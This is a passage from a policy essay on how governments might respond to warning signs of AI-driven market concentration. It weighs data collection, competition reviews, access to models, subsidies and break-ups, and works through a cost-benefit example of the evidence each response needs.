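The strength of the response should depend on the strength of the evidence, and on how hard the response would be to undo.

| What the analyst knows | Reasonable response | Main danger of responding |
|---|---|---|
| The gap has widened, but little else has changed | Collect better and faster data | Extra paperwork for firms |
| The gap, turnover among leaders and independent records agree | Review competition, widen access to models, help weaker firms adopt AI | Subsidies that enrich AI suppliers or keep failing firms alive |
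| Direct evidence shows that leaders are blocking rivals or controlling the rules | Break up firms, regulate prices, restrict ownership or AI's role in decisions | Slower productivity growth |

When the warning sign is weak, statistical offices could start calculating productivity gaps between firms in law, finance and software, link firms' answers about AI use to tax records, and publish a provisional gap for large firms within a year. This would help even if the warning proved false, because governments need the same data to judge whether AI is raising productivity.

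When several warning signs appear together, a competition review would examine whether the leaders have bought promising rivals, signed exclusive contracts or made it expensive for customers to leave. Carvalho concludes that competition policy is a critical tool. A review can begin before anyone is sure why the leaders are ahead, and it can end without doing much damage if they turn out simply to be better.

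Access to models matters most where one supplier gives a leading firm better terms than the firm's competitors get. Regulators could require the supplier to offer equal terms and to let customers move their data elsewhere. But some models are good enough at hacking that misuse would be dangerous, so access to those would have to be widened by vetting more users rather than by open release.

Support for AI adoption suits industries where weak firms lack skills or advice. Subsidising AI subscriptions is riskier. If a dominant supplier charges each laundry £8,000 per worker and the government pays £1,000 of that, the supplier might raise its price to nearly £9,000. Before subsidising subscriptions, the government should therefore check whether customers can switch suppliers. It should also remove rules that allow established firms to use AI but keep newcomers out. Kapoor and colleagues cite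 bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress.

Direct evidence that a leading firm is entrenched would include documents showing that it wrote a rule to exclude its rivals, a government service that cannot change supplier, or failed attempts to enter the market by firms at least as efficient as the leader. A long productivity lead alone would not qualify, because a firm can stay ahead by continuing to improve.

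Kulveit and colleagues suggest heavier measures, including taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own or decide. They acknowledge that these measures often sacrifice value, and that the more value they sacrifice, the harder firms will try to get around them. A country that adopts them when others do not might also fall behind economically. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps.

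### The cost of being wrong

An invented example shows how much evidence each response needs. Suppose an industry produces £20 billion of value added a year, and that if its leader becomes entrenched, everyone else together will lose £1 billion a year for ten years.

A break-up prevents half of that loss, or £5 billion. But it slows the industry's productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for five years, so output is 2% lower by the fifth year and stays 2% lower. Over the ten years, this costs 16% of one year's output, or £3.2 billion. The break-up is worth its cost only if the chance that the leader is becoming entrenched is above 3.2/5, or 64%.

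| Response | Cost over ten years | Loss prevented if the warning is right | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data, which bring other responses forward | £5 million | £100 million | 5% |
| Competition review, access and support for adoption | £0.5 billion | £2 billion | 25% |
| Break-up | £3.2 billion | £5 billion | 64% |

In the earlier false-alarm example, a wider gap alone gave a 16% chance of real concentration, and a second, independent sign raised it to 37%. On these numbers, the gap alone would justify only collecting better data. Two signs would justify a review and support for weaker firms, but not a break-up.

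Acting on a warning could do serious harm by slowing productivity growth, because a wider gap is often a sign of innovation. Action against the leading equipment makers as AT&T's monopoly ended, for example, might have hurt the new competitors. Slower adoption can also do harm that isn't financial. Kapoor and colleagues point to resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

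Acting late has costs too. In the example, if the warning is right, each year's delay loses £0.5 billion that a break-up would have saved. At a 37% chance that it is right, waiting a year for more evidence costs about £0.2 billion on average, much less than the £3.2 billion cost of an unnecessary break-up. But this assumes that a break-up would work just as well a year later, when the rivals may have closed and their skilled staff moved on, or the leader may have gained enough influence to prevent any action.

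The case for a break-up is much stronger if economic concentration could lead to permanent political control. If the loss were ten times as large, a break-up would be worthwhile at a 6% chance of lasting concentration. In the false-alarm example, 10% of industries were heading for lasting concentration before anyone looked at the gap, so the government would have reason to break up the leaders of every industry on the list, and the warning would make no difference to the decision.

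Governments can deal with that larger danger more directly by limiting secret political donations, buying essential AI systems from more than one supplier, and requiring outside checks on who controls the most powerful models. These safeguards protect against the political routes even when no industry's productivity gap has changed, and they would slow ordinary firms' adoption of AI far less than breaking up their industries' leaders would.
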